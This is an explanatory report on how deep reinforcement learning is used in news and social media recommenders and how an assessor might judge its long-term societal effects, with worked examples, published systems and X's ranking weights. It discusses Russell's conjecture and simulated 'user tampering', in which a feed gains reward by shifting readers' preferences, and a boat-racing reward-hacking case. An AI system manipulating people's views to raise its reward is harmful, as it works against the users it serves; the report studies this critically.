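# Assessing the long-term societal effects of deep reinforcement learning in news and social media feeds

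## How a feed learns from its users and why its long-run effects are in question

A feed is a personalised list of news items, posts or videos, selected and ordered by software called a recommender. Amazon ran the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s, to suggest purchases, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies began to build their products around recommenders only in the 2010s, as Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Most recommenders rank items by how the user is likely to respond in the next few seconds or minutes. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and feedback to choose actions that maximise total reward over time, so a company can use it to rank for later outcomes, such as whether the user comes back next week. Such a system may learn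 to favour things people are glad to have read. It may also receive more reward once its users' tastes or opinions have shifted, and how far that happens on real feeds is an open question.

### From the catalogue to the screen

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how large recommenders usually narrow the available items in stages. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses fast, rough methods to select a few hundred or a few thousand items that might suit the user from the remaining pool, which can contain billions. Ranking scores each candidate using dozens or hundreds of signals about the item, the user and the moment. Finally, re-ranking compares the best candidates with one another, for instance to stop a single publisher from filling the list.

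Published systems follow this pattern, with exceptions. X's notes to the code of its For You feed (2026) describe retrieval followed by ranking with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single transformer, built at Netflix, that replaces the separate stages and generates the entire homepage. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a system will have a distinct ranking step to inspect.

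In feeds that have a scoring stage, most of the personalisation happens there. The score usually adds up several machine-learning predictions, each multiplied by a weight that people choose. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified example from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The predicted chance of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and expected viewing time has a weight of 4. The item loses points for the likelihood that it comes from a fake account (6), is low-quality news (7) or is clickbait (10). Under these weights, a 2% chance of a share raises an item's score as much as a 20% chance of a like.

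The positive terms in that sum all measure engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people take to correlate with value to the user, the company or someone else. The correlation can be poor. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains that companies rely on engagement anyway because they have no good way to measure how much showing one post to one user at one moment contributes to the things they may care about, such as revenue, returning users or even civic goals. Engagement, by contrast, gives them feedback on every item almost at once.

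### Predicting a click, exploring and planning ahead

A hypothetical news app uses a ranker that learns to predict clicks. Its owner plans to replace the ranker with a deep RL system that learns from a different signal, a reward for return visits over 30 days. Both would sort the same candidate articles, and a reader might not notice the switch on the first day.

The app's current ranker is trained by supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples. Each example records a headline shown to a reader and whether the reader clicked it. From millions of these records, the model learns to predict clicks for new pairs of reader and headline, based in effect on how similar readers responded to similar articles. The app then puts the articles with the highest predictions at the top. The training does not take into account what the reader does after the click.

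A predictor of this kind learns only from articles that the app has already chosen to show, so it can underrate a new subject because it has too little data. Bandit algorithms address this problem by sometimes showing an item whose appeal is uncertain and learning from the response, giving up a few clicks now to make better choices later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Search, Recommendation, and Online Advertising* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2018) cites LinUCB, a news recommender from 2010 that picked articles in this way to maximise total clicks. A bandit algorithm takes account of how showing an article will improve its own knowledge, but it has no state transition, which means it does not model how the article might change the reader.

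RL drops that restriction. It usually models the problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines these parts for a media feed. The table applies them to the news app, with one day as the time step.

| Part | Meaning | In the news app |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the recommender knows about the user at a given moment | The reader's recent clicks by topic, days since the last visit, device |
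| Action | What it shows | The ordered list of articles for that day |
| Reward | The number that training maximises | 1 if the reader returns the next day, 0 otherwise |
| Transition | The probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action | How the reader's record is likely to look tomorrow, after today's list |
| Discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one | How much a visit on day 30 counts beside a visit tomorrow |

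A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. The system observes the state, shows a list, records the reward and the new state, and adjusts the policy so that choices followed by high reward become more likely.

The state records a user's behaviour and can miss the reasons for it. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The recommender holds the same state for both, yet they will respond differently to an article on national politics. Their opinions and interests are not part of the state but still affect what happens next. Any influence the feed has on those opinions enters the calculation through the transition, whether or not the designers considered it.

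What training maximises is the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards, or return. With r for the reward at each step and γ for the discount factor, the return from time t is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + γ³·rₜ₊₄ + …

In the news app, the sum stops after 30 terms. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the first term remains and the recommender is myopic, meaning that it maximises only the immediate response. If γ is 0.9 per day, a visit on day 30 counts for less than 5% of a visit tomorrow. At 0.99, it counts for about 75%. The length of a step matters as much as the value of γ. If the engineers treated each article as a step, instead of each day, and a reader saw 50 articles a day, a γ of 0.99 would shrink the visit on day 30 to less than a millionth of its value. A system with a supposedly monthly horizon would in practice optimise for the next few hundred articles.

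Deep RL uses a neural network to represent the policy or the value of actions. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) explain why this was needed in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Early RL systems stored their policies as large tables that gave an action for every state. A feed has too many states for this to work. Ten topics counted over three periods, with five levels for each count, already make about 9 × 10²⁰ possible states, far more than there are readers to learn from. A network replaces the table with a function that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it can act in states that never came up in training. It can also work out useful features from raw data, where older methods needed an expert to prepare them. The drawback is that nobody can read the policy row by row.

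Trial and error on live readers is slow, and bad trials drive readers away. The reward may also arrive days or weeks after the action. Developers therefore often train the system before exposing it to live readers. *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Long-Term User Behavior Prediction in Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2025) describes offline RL, in which the system learns from a fixed set of logged states, actions and rewards without further contact with users. *RecoMind* (2025) uses a simulator of user feedback instead.

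An RL system does not necessarily have a long horizon. *RecoMind* counts rewards only until the user leaves the platform. At Netflix, Wang and colleagues sum the reward over a single homepage, and the RL version of their system has not yet shipped. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work with an even shorter horizon. In that work, RL has become a standard last stage of training for recommenders built on language models, and the system typically earns its reward for predicting the one item that the user chose next. Conversely, a model that does no planning can still optimize for a long-run goal through the scores it uses. Netflix, for example, runs experiments on users to tune its scores for individual titles so that they track long-term satisfaction. The news app's 30-day horizon therefore matters more than whether the app uses RL.

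### What a longer horizon could improve

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click, which by Narayanan's account led to a flood of clickbait thumbnails. The company then switched to expected watch time, a better proxy but still a measure of the response to a single video. RL can also credit an item for what happens after it is shown. Zhao and colleagues say one of its main advantages is that a system can identify items that bring a small immediate reward but contribute a great deal in the long run.

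Some evidence suggests that later behaviour carries information that a click does not. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that when users opened an item for less than a second, they were much less likely to then save something or follow a link, and more likely to abandon the session immediately. A system that also counts these later actions can score such a brief view as a failure, even though it would be a success if only clicks were counted.

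The news app's owner could make the argument with an example (the numbers are invented). Suppose a month of teasing headlines draws 12 clicks per 100 articles shown and brings a typical reader back on 9 days, while a month of clear headlines over solid reporting draws 8 clicks per 100 and brings the reader back on 11 days. The present ranker favours the teasers and the planned one favours the reporting. If readers return because the app has kept them well informed, the change is good for them and for the business, and an assessor would be wrong to treat a long horizon as suspect in itself. Stray and colleagues note that subscription services need to keep their users and that current recommenders struggle with long-term outcomes.

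A month of articles that draw the same reader into a running political quarrel might bring the reader back on 13 days. The planned system counts return visits but not the reasons for them, so it would favour the quarrel over the reporting, just as it favoured the reporting over the teasers.

### Where the worry comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the worry in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a feed designed to maximise clicks can get more of them not only by learning what people like and supplying it, but also by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict.

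The argument is that what people click on depends on their preferences, and what they see can alter those preferences. Some preferences make people more predictable, and predictable people click more because the feed can better select items for them. A system that adjusts itself to raise clicks over time will therefore learn to favour sequences of items that make users more predictable, even if no engineer intends it. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so users' views should drift towards the extremes. He even suggested that this effect had contributed substantially to the resurgence of fascism and to the weakening of the European Union and NATO. A later essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), makes the general point more cautiously, saying that human preferences are malleable and that a machine might gradually make them easier to satisfy,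 much as culture and propaganda have long shaped them.

This is a conjecture, and some of its steps are weaker than others. A myopic click predictor is not rewarded for later clicks, so its training does not favor items for changing people. It may still change them as a by-product, but that is a different problem with a different mechanism. The full argument requires a system that counts later rewards, so it applies more directly to the news app's planned ranker than to its present one. Changing a person's politics through a list of articles is also presumably hard, and any gain from doing so might be negligible compared with the gain from matching the person's existing tastes. Users also do not look very predictable so far. According to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and with a little over 5% on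 TikTok. Those rates count against the idea that feeds have already made their users easy to predict, although they do not rule out small shifts that add up over many people.

Whittlestone and colleagues place Russell's case within a broader distinction between two problems with rewards. A reward can be misspecified, so that the system does something its designers did not want. In their example, designers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The system learned to drive in circles knocking over targets and never finished the race. A reward can also capture exactly what the designers wanted and still harm other people, and Whittlestone and colleagues put feeds in this category. Engagement may rise because people find things they enjoy or because they see provocative and divisive material, and the company profits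 either way.

The difference affects who will notice the problem. YouTube's clickbait came largely from a misspecified reward. It annoyed the company's own customers, and the company replaced the measure. When the reward serves the company, its dashboards show success and nobody inside has an obvious motive to look further. A reward for return visits could go wrong in either way. Readers might open the app out of irritation at its notifications and soon delete it, which the company would want to fix. Or they might return daily, angrier each month, while every business figure improves. An assessor who asks only whether the system does what the company intended will miss the second outcome.

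Russell and Whittlestone and colleagues offer arguments, but neither work tracks users over time to see whether a feed changed them. Kasirzadeh and Evans produced the effect, which they call user tampering, in simulated users, but a simulated user changes in whatever way the programmer has specified. Evidence from real people is mixed, according to the review by Stray and colleagues. Several simulations suggested that optimising for engagement narrows what people see, whereas research on working news recommenders found their selections at least as diverse as those of human editors. Political polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before social media existed. When researchers paid Americans to stay off social media for several weeks, measures of disagreement on issues fell slightly. A similar trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina found that hostility between ethnic groups rose,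 apparently because some participants met few people from other groups offline. Both trials compare using social media with not using it, so they provide little evidence about how ranking methods differ in their effects, and even less about RL.

### Readers and public discourse

The possible harms discussed so far fall on individual users. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan distinguishes these from harms to society that are more than the sum of individual harms. He counts damage to mental health as individual even when it is widespread. His example of a societal harm is the effect on institutions. Journalism has standards of fairness and science has standards of accuracy, and each has developed ways of sorting good work from bad. A feed that distributes their output by engagement rewards other qualities, and Narayanan argues that this weakens the institutions'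 own standards and makes them less trustworthy. This too is more an argument about mechanism than a measured effect, but if he is right, studies of individual readers would not detect the harm.

In the news app, the effects on individual readers can differ from the effects on society. Newspapers might see which articles the ranker favours and assign more reporters to political quarrels and fewer to local courts. Public discourse would then be poorer even if no reader's opinions or preferences had changed. Alternatively, half the readers might move left and half move right by the same amount. The average opinion would stay the same, but the two halves would find it harder to talk to each other. Individual values also often operate over shorter periods than societal ones, as Stray and colleagues observe, and 30 days of return visits is a short period in the life of a newspaper.

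The assessor of the news app has to reach a view before launch, when no reader has yet spent a month with the new ranker. The assessor first finds out what the system optimises, over what horizon and for which content, and then tests whether it gains by changing its readers. The next steps are to decide which changes would count as harm and to forecast the likely changes in readers and in what gets published. Experiments on a limited number of real users follow. If the results call for it, the engineers alter the reward or the training. The assessor also documents the findings and sets up monitoring for the months after launch.

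## Finding out whether and how the system uses reinforcement learning

The owner of the news app describes the planned ranker as a deep RL system with a 30-day horizon. The assessor needs to know which decisions the learned policy controls, what it records about each reader, how far ahead it counts reward, whose choices produced its training data and how often it changes. Most of this is missing from the owner's description. The engineers can explain it all, but the assessor needs to check their account against the code and the logs, because a forgotten default setting can matter more than the design document.

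### Questions to ask and records to check

| Question | Where to find the answer | What to look out for |
|---|---|---|
| Which stage does the policy control? | Serving code, architecture diagram | Later stages that reorder or overrule its choices |
| What does the state record? | Feature list, sample of training records | Signals of opinion or mood; items shown but not clicked |
| How long is a step, and how far ahead does reward count? | Step length, discount factor and cut-off in the training code | A "monthly" reward that fades within hours |
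| Does the system learn from logs, a simulator or live users? | List of training data, experiment settings | Logs that a different policy produced |
| Do the logs give the probability of each choice? | Log format | Missing values, or a ranker that never varies its choice |
| How often do the policy and the reward change? | Retraining schedule, release history | Changes made after the assessment |
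| Who sets the weights in the final score, and to improve which figure? | Tuning scripts, launch reports | A longer horizon than the model's own |

Facebook's RL system for notifications, built on the Horizon platform the company described in 2018, shows how complete such records can be. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, considers Facebook's description the clearest public account of what it takes to run RL in a live product. The system either sent or dropped each candidate notification. The log recorded the state, the choice, the probability the system gave it, the other choices available, several business metrics and the state at the next decision. Horizon combined the metrics into a reward only at training time, using weights that the engineers supplied. With records like these, an assessor can recalculate the reward under other weights and see which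 past decisions would have scored well.

Horizon also had a tool for checking whether a problem needed RL. It fitted a model to the logs to predict the next state and the reward. If nothing in the current state helped predict the next one, an ordinary predictive score was enough. If no feature of the state both responded to the system's choices and predicted reward, a bandit algorithm was enough.

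The assessor of the news app can ask for the same analysis for another purpose. Suppose what the app shows a reader affects the share of their clicks that go to political quarrels, and that share predicts return visits. A policy with a 30-day horizon could then earn reward by raising the share. The assessor would need a separate test to find out whether it does.

### Systems described by their builders

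Deep RL came to news feeds early. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DRN*, used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of showing a given article in a given state. Zheng and colleagues supplemented click data with information on how users return, and tested the system in a commercial news app. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Explicit User-Item Interactions Modeling*, illustrate the reasoning with two articles that a reader is equally likely to click. One is a thunderstorm alert and the other is about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The alert probably ends the reader's interest in the subject, while the Bryant article may lead to more reading about basketball, so it has the higher long-term reward. (The alert might of course be more useful to the reader.)

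Other builders used RL for different parts of a product. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained to propose videos on YouTube. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) presents FeedRec, a system developed using shopping logs from JD.com. Rawat also describes a system that promoted new products on the shopping site Taobao.

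Two papers from July 2026 show more recent practice. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at AI VK in Moscow train an RL system to recommend music. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes models at Pinterest that predict rewards from later behaviour without RL training.

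| System | Method | Reward | Horizon | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News app, by Zheng and colleagues | Deep Q-learning | Clicks and return pattern | Future reward included | Outperformed the alternatives offline and live |
| Facebook notifications, described by Rawat | Deep Q-network | Interactions and activity, less a penalty for sending | Includes value that arrives long after sending | More activity and meaningful interactions |
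| YouTube, by Chen and colleagues | REINFORCE | User activity; zero without a click | 4–10 hours | Changes of less than 1% in live tests |
| FeedRec, by Zou and colleagues | Q-network and learned simulator | Clicks, browsing depth, speed of return | Discount of 0.9 per item | Offline estimate: 3.9 days between visits, against 5.7 for the best alternative |
| New products on Taobao, described by Rawat | RL score added to click prediction | Value over a product's early life | Discount of 0.5 per day | 8.67% more page views and 18.03% more sales by value for new products |
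| Pinterest, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* | Supervised prediction | Later downloads and screenshots, among other signals | Rest of the session | 0.36% more sessions with a meaningful action |
| Music, by Matveev and colleagues | REINFORCE | Likes and share of track heard | One session, discount of 0.9 per track | Offline estimate: 2% more reward than the best supervised model |

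The live RL systems in the table mostly had limited control. YouTube's policy was one of many sources of candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the combined pool. Taobao's engineers capped the weight of the RL score relative to the conventional click prediction. At Facebook, a controller kept the number of notifications close to the old system's. The news app's policy would order the articles directly, which would give it more influence over what people see than any of these three had.

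The states differ too. University of Waterloo course slides on *DRN A deep reinforcement learning framework for news recommendation* list features of the articles a user clicked over five periods, from the last hour to the last year. Taobao's state described a product's history, so the policy could not plan around an individual shopper. YouTube's summarised a user's past activity but left out videos the user had not clicked, because Chen and colleagues assumed that users were unlikely to notice them. That assumption would be riskier in a news app, where people often read headlines without opening the article. A month of unopened headlines could change a reader's views, but such a state would not record them.

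A system described as "long-term" in a paper's title can also give little weight to later rewards. FeedRec's data averaged about 13 items per visit. At a discount factor of 0.9 per item, a reward that arrives 13 items later counts for about a quarter of an immediate one. After 50 items, it counts for about half a percent. FeedRec's reward includes the time until the next visit, but discounting makes that time matter much less for items shown early in a long visit.

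### Learning from an older policy's logs

The news app has plenty of logs, but its click-predicting ranker produced them. The planned system would have to learn what a new policy is worth from choices that another policy made, which engineers call off-policy learning. Without a correction, the system confuses frequency with merit, because an article that the old ranker showed often had more chances to earn reward. The usual correction, in the form Chen and colleagues used at YouTube, works as follows:

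1. Take one logged decision, consisting of the user's state s, the item shown a, and the discounted reward R that followed.
2. Find β(a|s), the probability that the old policy would show this item in this state.
3. Calculate π(a|s), the probability that the new policy would show it.
4. Divide the new probability by the old one to get a weight, w = π(a|s) / β(a|s).
5. Adjust the new policy to make the logged choice more likely, by an amount proportional to w × R. Then repeat with the next record.

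Suppose the old news ranker showed a report from a local court to 2% of readers in a certain state, and the new policy would show it to 10%. Each record of the report gets a weight of 5 to make up for its rarity in the logs. If the probability of showing a story about a political quarrel falls from 40% to 20%, that story's records get a weight of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with ten items, with rewards from 1 to 10. The old policy chose the worst item ten times as often as the best. By their formula, an uncorrected learner eventually chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its past frequency. It picks the best item as often as the worst, less than 5% of the time, and its average reward is 5.5 out of a possible 10. With the correction, the learner settled on the best item.

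On a real feed, the second step is often difficult. YouTube's logs mixed the choices of many recommenders, some of which did not use probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore trained part of their network to estimate how likely the mixture was to choose each video. They also limited the weights to about 20 so that a few heavily weighted records could not dominate the training. When they raised the limit to about 150, watch time fell by 0.52%.

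A feed also shows several items at once, and the basic method tends to put nearly all the probability on one item. If a policy makes K independent draws, an item with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Chen and colleagues optimised this probability instead, which multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. When K is 16, the factor is close to 16 for an item the policy rarely picks, about 3 at a probability of 10% and less than 0.1 at 30%. Training therefore stops promoting an item once it is likely to appear, which leaves room for others. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one of the items and that the value of each does not depend on the rest, but neither assumption fits a news page with three articles about the same story.

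The correction has a more serious limit when the system has a long horizon. The weight w adjusts only for the item shown now, but R also depends on everything the old policy showed afterwards. A full correction would multiply w by another ratio for each later decision. The product quickly becomes unusable, since thirty ratios of 1.5 give almost 200,000 and thirty ratios of 0.5 give about a billionth. Chen and colleagues kept a single ratio and accepted some bias. In the news app, a single ratio would estimate the effect of one new list followed by 29 days of the old ranker, although readers would actually get 30 days of new lists.

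Matveev and colleagues tried a compromise for music by multiplying up to ten ratios and limiting the result. Their preferred offline estimate of the reward per session was 0.613 without correction, 0.625 with one ratio and 0.631 with ten. Fifteen ratios did no better. The gains are small, and ten ratios would cover only a third of the news app's month.

Weighting the data cannot recover the outcome of a choice that the old policy never made. The usual remedy, as with bandit algorithms, is to explore deliberately. When Chen and colleagues drew some recommendations at random according to the policy's own probabilities, watch time did not change significantly. Training on data from the 5% of users who received such recommendations then raised watch time by 0.07%. The assessor should ask whether the news app has explored in this way, on how many readers, and which articles the editors excluded.

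Estimates made entirely from logs need similar care. Matveev and colleagues scored their RL policy in three ways. The logged sessions averaged 0.59, and the three estimates for the new policy were 0.54, 0.63 and 1.47. They attribute the highest figure to the limit on the weights and to errors in estimating the old policy. All three methods ranked the RL policy first but disagreed about the size of the gain. Zou and colleagues found that standard deep Q-learning on their logs improved for about 40 rounds of training and then deteriorated rapidly, which is why FeedRec also trains on responses from a simulator. If the news app's owner uses logs alone to forecast more return visits, the assessor can ask whether the same method correctly reproduces the return rate under the old ranker.

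### What the YouTube tests measured

The best-known live results come from YouTube. The basic correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos and increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, but did not significantly change watch time. In the next test, the top-K correction, a version for several items at once, raised watch time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

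The 0.85% does not measure the benefit of planning ahead. In each experiment, both groups had the same reward function and differed in the correction. No test set the discount factor to zero to see what a myopic version would achieve, and the simulations assumed that recommendations had no effect on the user's later state. Rawat concludes that the paper does not isolate a gain from the sequential part of the method. He also notes that the tests compared each version with the previous RL version, not with the supervised recommender that preceded them all.

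This result is therefore not evidence that a longer horizon brings readers back, or that YouTube's policy benefited from changing its users. The owner of the news app could test the first claim by training a second version with a discount factor of zero and everything else unchanged. If the two versions perform equally well, the 30-day horizon adds risk for no measured benefit.

### Retraining and planning ahead

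The news app would still have a feedback loop if it kept the supervised ranker. The ranker puts some articles at the top, readers click on what they see there, and the next round of training uses those clicks. If repeated exposure makes some readers more interested in political quarrels, the next version will learn this from their clicks and rank such articles higher for them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* cites earlier arguments that such loops can make recommendations more uniform and reduce return visits.

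An RL ranker can place an article higher because of its effect on what the reader clicks later. Suppose a court report has a 10% chance of a click today and a story about a political quarrel has an 8% chance. Showing the quarrel story also makes the reader more interested in politics, which adds 0.05 clicks tomorrow on average. A click predictor with accurate estimates puts the court report first, and retraining it every night doesn't change the order as long as the same-day click probabilities stay the same. An RL ranker with a discount factor of 0.9 values the quarrel story at 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125 clicks and puts it first.

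The retrained predictor can still reach the same outcome as the RL ranker. If an election lifts the quarrel's click rate to 11%, the predictor will promote it, and the added exposure may keep the rate high after the election. The predictor amplifies changes that already increase clicks on the day, whereas the RL ranker can also pursue changes that reduce clicks at first. To look for this, the assessor can run a trial of the new ranker and count how often it passes over articles with a higher predicted click rate. Some of those cases will result from random exploration or editorial rules, so the count is only a starting point.

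Pinterest's method falls between the two. For one reward, its engineers add up what a user does after seeing an item, giving later actions less weight, and train a supervised model to predict the total. The ranking score combines this prediction with predictions of immediate actions. The first model estimates an item's value under the policy that produced its training data. Once that model changes what people see, the next model estimates values under the changed policy. Repeating these two steps approximates policy iteration, a standard RL method, even though each model is trained by supervised learning. An assessor who searched the code only for RL algorithms would miss this process.

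Tuning the score can also make a system optimise for longer-term effects. Pinterest's engineers chose weights that held immediate engagement steady while improving measures of retention, and ran tests on the home feed for three to four weeks. Keeping the versions that do best over a month selects for effects over that month, even if each model predicts only the rest of a session. This process is slower and cruder than RL because it tries a few versions instead of learning from every decision, but it could still favour a version that changes people in ways that keep them coming back.

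The reward can change quickly. Pinterest introduced a penalty for items that users opened for less than a second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were worsening among less active users, so the engineers shortened the threshold for that group. New infrastructure had also cut the time from an idea for a reward to an experiment from about three weeks to two days. At that pace, the reward the assessor examined might no longer be in use a month later.

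Planning can also take place after training. Matveev and colleagues used their models to simulate several possible sequences of eight tracks, predict the listener's response to each, and recommend the first track of the best sequence. With enough simulated sequences, a supervised model scored about as well as the RL policy and sometimes slightly better. This shows that a supervised model can look ahead if the serving code makes it do so, but not that real listeners would be happier, because the same model of listeners was used to choose the tracks and judge the result.

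### How much RL there is in today's feeds

Public evidence shows that RL has worked in large recommendation products, but not how common it is. In 2026, Rawat reviewed RL applications outside games, robotics and language models and found few in actual use, only some of them adequately documented. Pinterest's engineers, who chose a different method, explain that RL needs a lot of interaction data, has to choose among an enormous number of items, and depends on rewards that may not carry over from one part of a product to another.

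Some newer systems use RL in production, though not necessarily to plan over a user's future. Matveev and colleagues mention OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, and OxygenREC. In their view, the RL in these systems trains the recommender to agree with an existing ranking model rather than optimising long-term reward. Kuaishou has also published work on using RL to shorten the time until a user's next visit, which is closer to the news app's plan. Matveev and colleagues have not yet tested their own system on live users, but they intend to compare its offline scores with live tests on a short-video platform.

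Companies choose what to publish, and a feed may have changed several times since its engineers described it. If no paper describes RL in a feed, that is therefore weak evidence that the feed does not use it, and an old paper is weak evidence that it still does. For the news app, the assessor can find out by reading the training and serving code, but outsiders studying a large platform usually have to rely on what the company has disclosed.

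## Examining what the reward counts and which content it favours

The owner of the news app says the planned ranker is rewarded for return visits, but the training code may also count other things. A return visit comes late and is hard to trace to any one article, so engineers often add faster signals, as Zheng and colleagues and Zou and colleagues did. The assessor needs the complete reward formula, including every weight and penalty, and must then find out which articles it favours.

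### What each signal measures

Most RL rewards, like ranking scores, are weighted sums. A ranking score is computed before anyone sees the article, so it adds up predicted behaviour, while an RL reward adds up the behaviour recorded afterwards. In both cases, a large weight on a signal favours articles that produce a lot of it.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 people from industry and academia compared their experience with such signals. Seven large platforms took part. The table combines some observations from the workshop with points that follow from the nature of each signal.

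| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Whether the headline or picture attracted the reader | Seconds | Favours headlines that promise more than the article gives |
| Watch or reading time | How long the item stayed in front of the reader | Seconds to minutes | Favours long items; includes time spent confused or away from the screen |
| Reply | Willingness to write something in response | Minutes to hours | Counts an angry answer the same as a friendly one |
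| Share | Willingness to pass the item on | Minutes to days | People also share things to mock them; heavily reshared items are often of poor quality |
| Return visit | The choice to open the app again | A day to several weeks | Habit, notifications and big news days also bring people back |
| Hide, mute or report | Rejection of the item or its author | Seconds | Few people use these controls, and organised groups can use them against opponents |
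| Survey answer | The reader's own judgement of the item | Whenever the app asks | Few answers, which depend on the wording |

A signal can also influence a feed without appearing in the reward. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the terms in the ranking formula from the metrics used to decide whether to launch a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks, and from the longer-term goals of teams and companies. If the news app's engineers added a survey term to the reward but rejected every version that lowered clicks in a two-week test, clicks would still determine which versions could launch. The assessor therefore needs the launch criteria as well as the formula.

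### Two articles and three weights

Suppose the news app lets readers comment, and its engineers are considering a reward that gives a click a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10 (all numbers in this example are invented). Two items are candidates for the top place: a calm report on the city budget and a post attacking the councillors who wrote the budget.

| | Calm report | Attack post |
|---|---|---|
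| Probability of a click | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Score from clicks and replies** | **0.22** | **0.50** |
| Predicted share of readers who would call it "worth my time" | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| **Score with the survey term added at a weight of 1** | **0.82** | **0.75** |

Without the survey term, the attack post scores 0.50, with 0.40 coming from replies, which is more than twice the report's score. Adding the survey term puts the report slightly ahead.

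The ranking is sensitive to the weights. Without the survey term, the attack post ranks first at any reply weight above about 0.67. With the survey term, the calm report ranks first only if the reply weight is below about 12.3. If the engineers keep the reply weight at 10 but cut the survey weight below 0.8, the attack post ranks first again. Engineers can make any of these changes in a minute, so the assessor should score a sample of articles under a range of weights, including the current ones.

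The survey figures in the table are also further apart than a platform's predictions would usually be. A platform can question only a small fraction of its users, so it trains a model to predict how the rest would answer. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. For a yes-or-no question to which about 40% of readers answer yes, well-calibrated predictions at that correlation would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so a difference of 0.35 between two articles would be very unusual. If the difference were 0.10, the survey term would need a weight of more than 2.8 to put the calm report ahead.

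### The weights X has published

Few companies disclose their weights, but X has done so more than once, beginning in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. NYU's CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* cites an early reading of the code in which a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet. The file had already changed once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* appeared, which may explain the difference. Negative reactions could carry much larger weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for negative feedback and −369 for reporting a tweet.

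In January 2026 X released new code built around a transformer adapted from the Grok-1 language model, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X updated the code in August. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which traced the updated code with the help of AI, found that the model makes about sixty predictions for each post, each with its own weight. A like still counts 0.5, but a reply now counts 5, copying a link to the post 20 and a report −234. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004.

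JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because they divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5. If the predicted chance is 5% for a like and 0.01% for a report, the first adds 0.025 to the score and the second subtracts about 0.023. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. An assessor who reads only the list of weights can therefore badly misjudge a reward, because its effect depends on each weight multiplied by its signal, and on how much that product varies from one article to the next.

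In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called the reply term the largest cause of "ragebait" on the platform, meaning posts that attract attention by provoking anger. When people replied angrily to such posts, the system showed them more. By Bier's account in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X then boosted the term 15-fold for friends' posts, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The code that JOPR describes makes a smaller change. For original posts between people who follow each other, it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, a fourfold increase. If the chance of a reply is 4%, the term now adds 0.80 to a friend's post and 0.20 to a stranger's. That could well push strangers' provocations down the list, but 404 Media quotes no data on the size of the effect.

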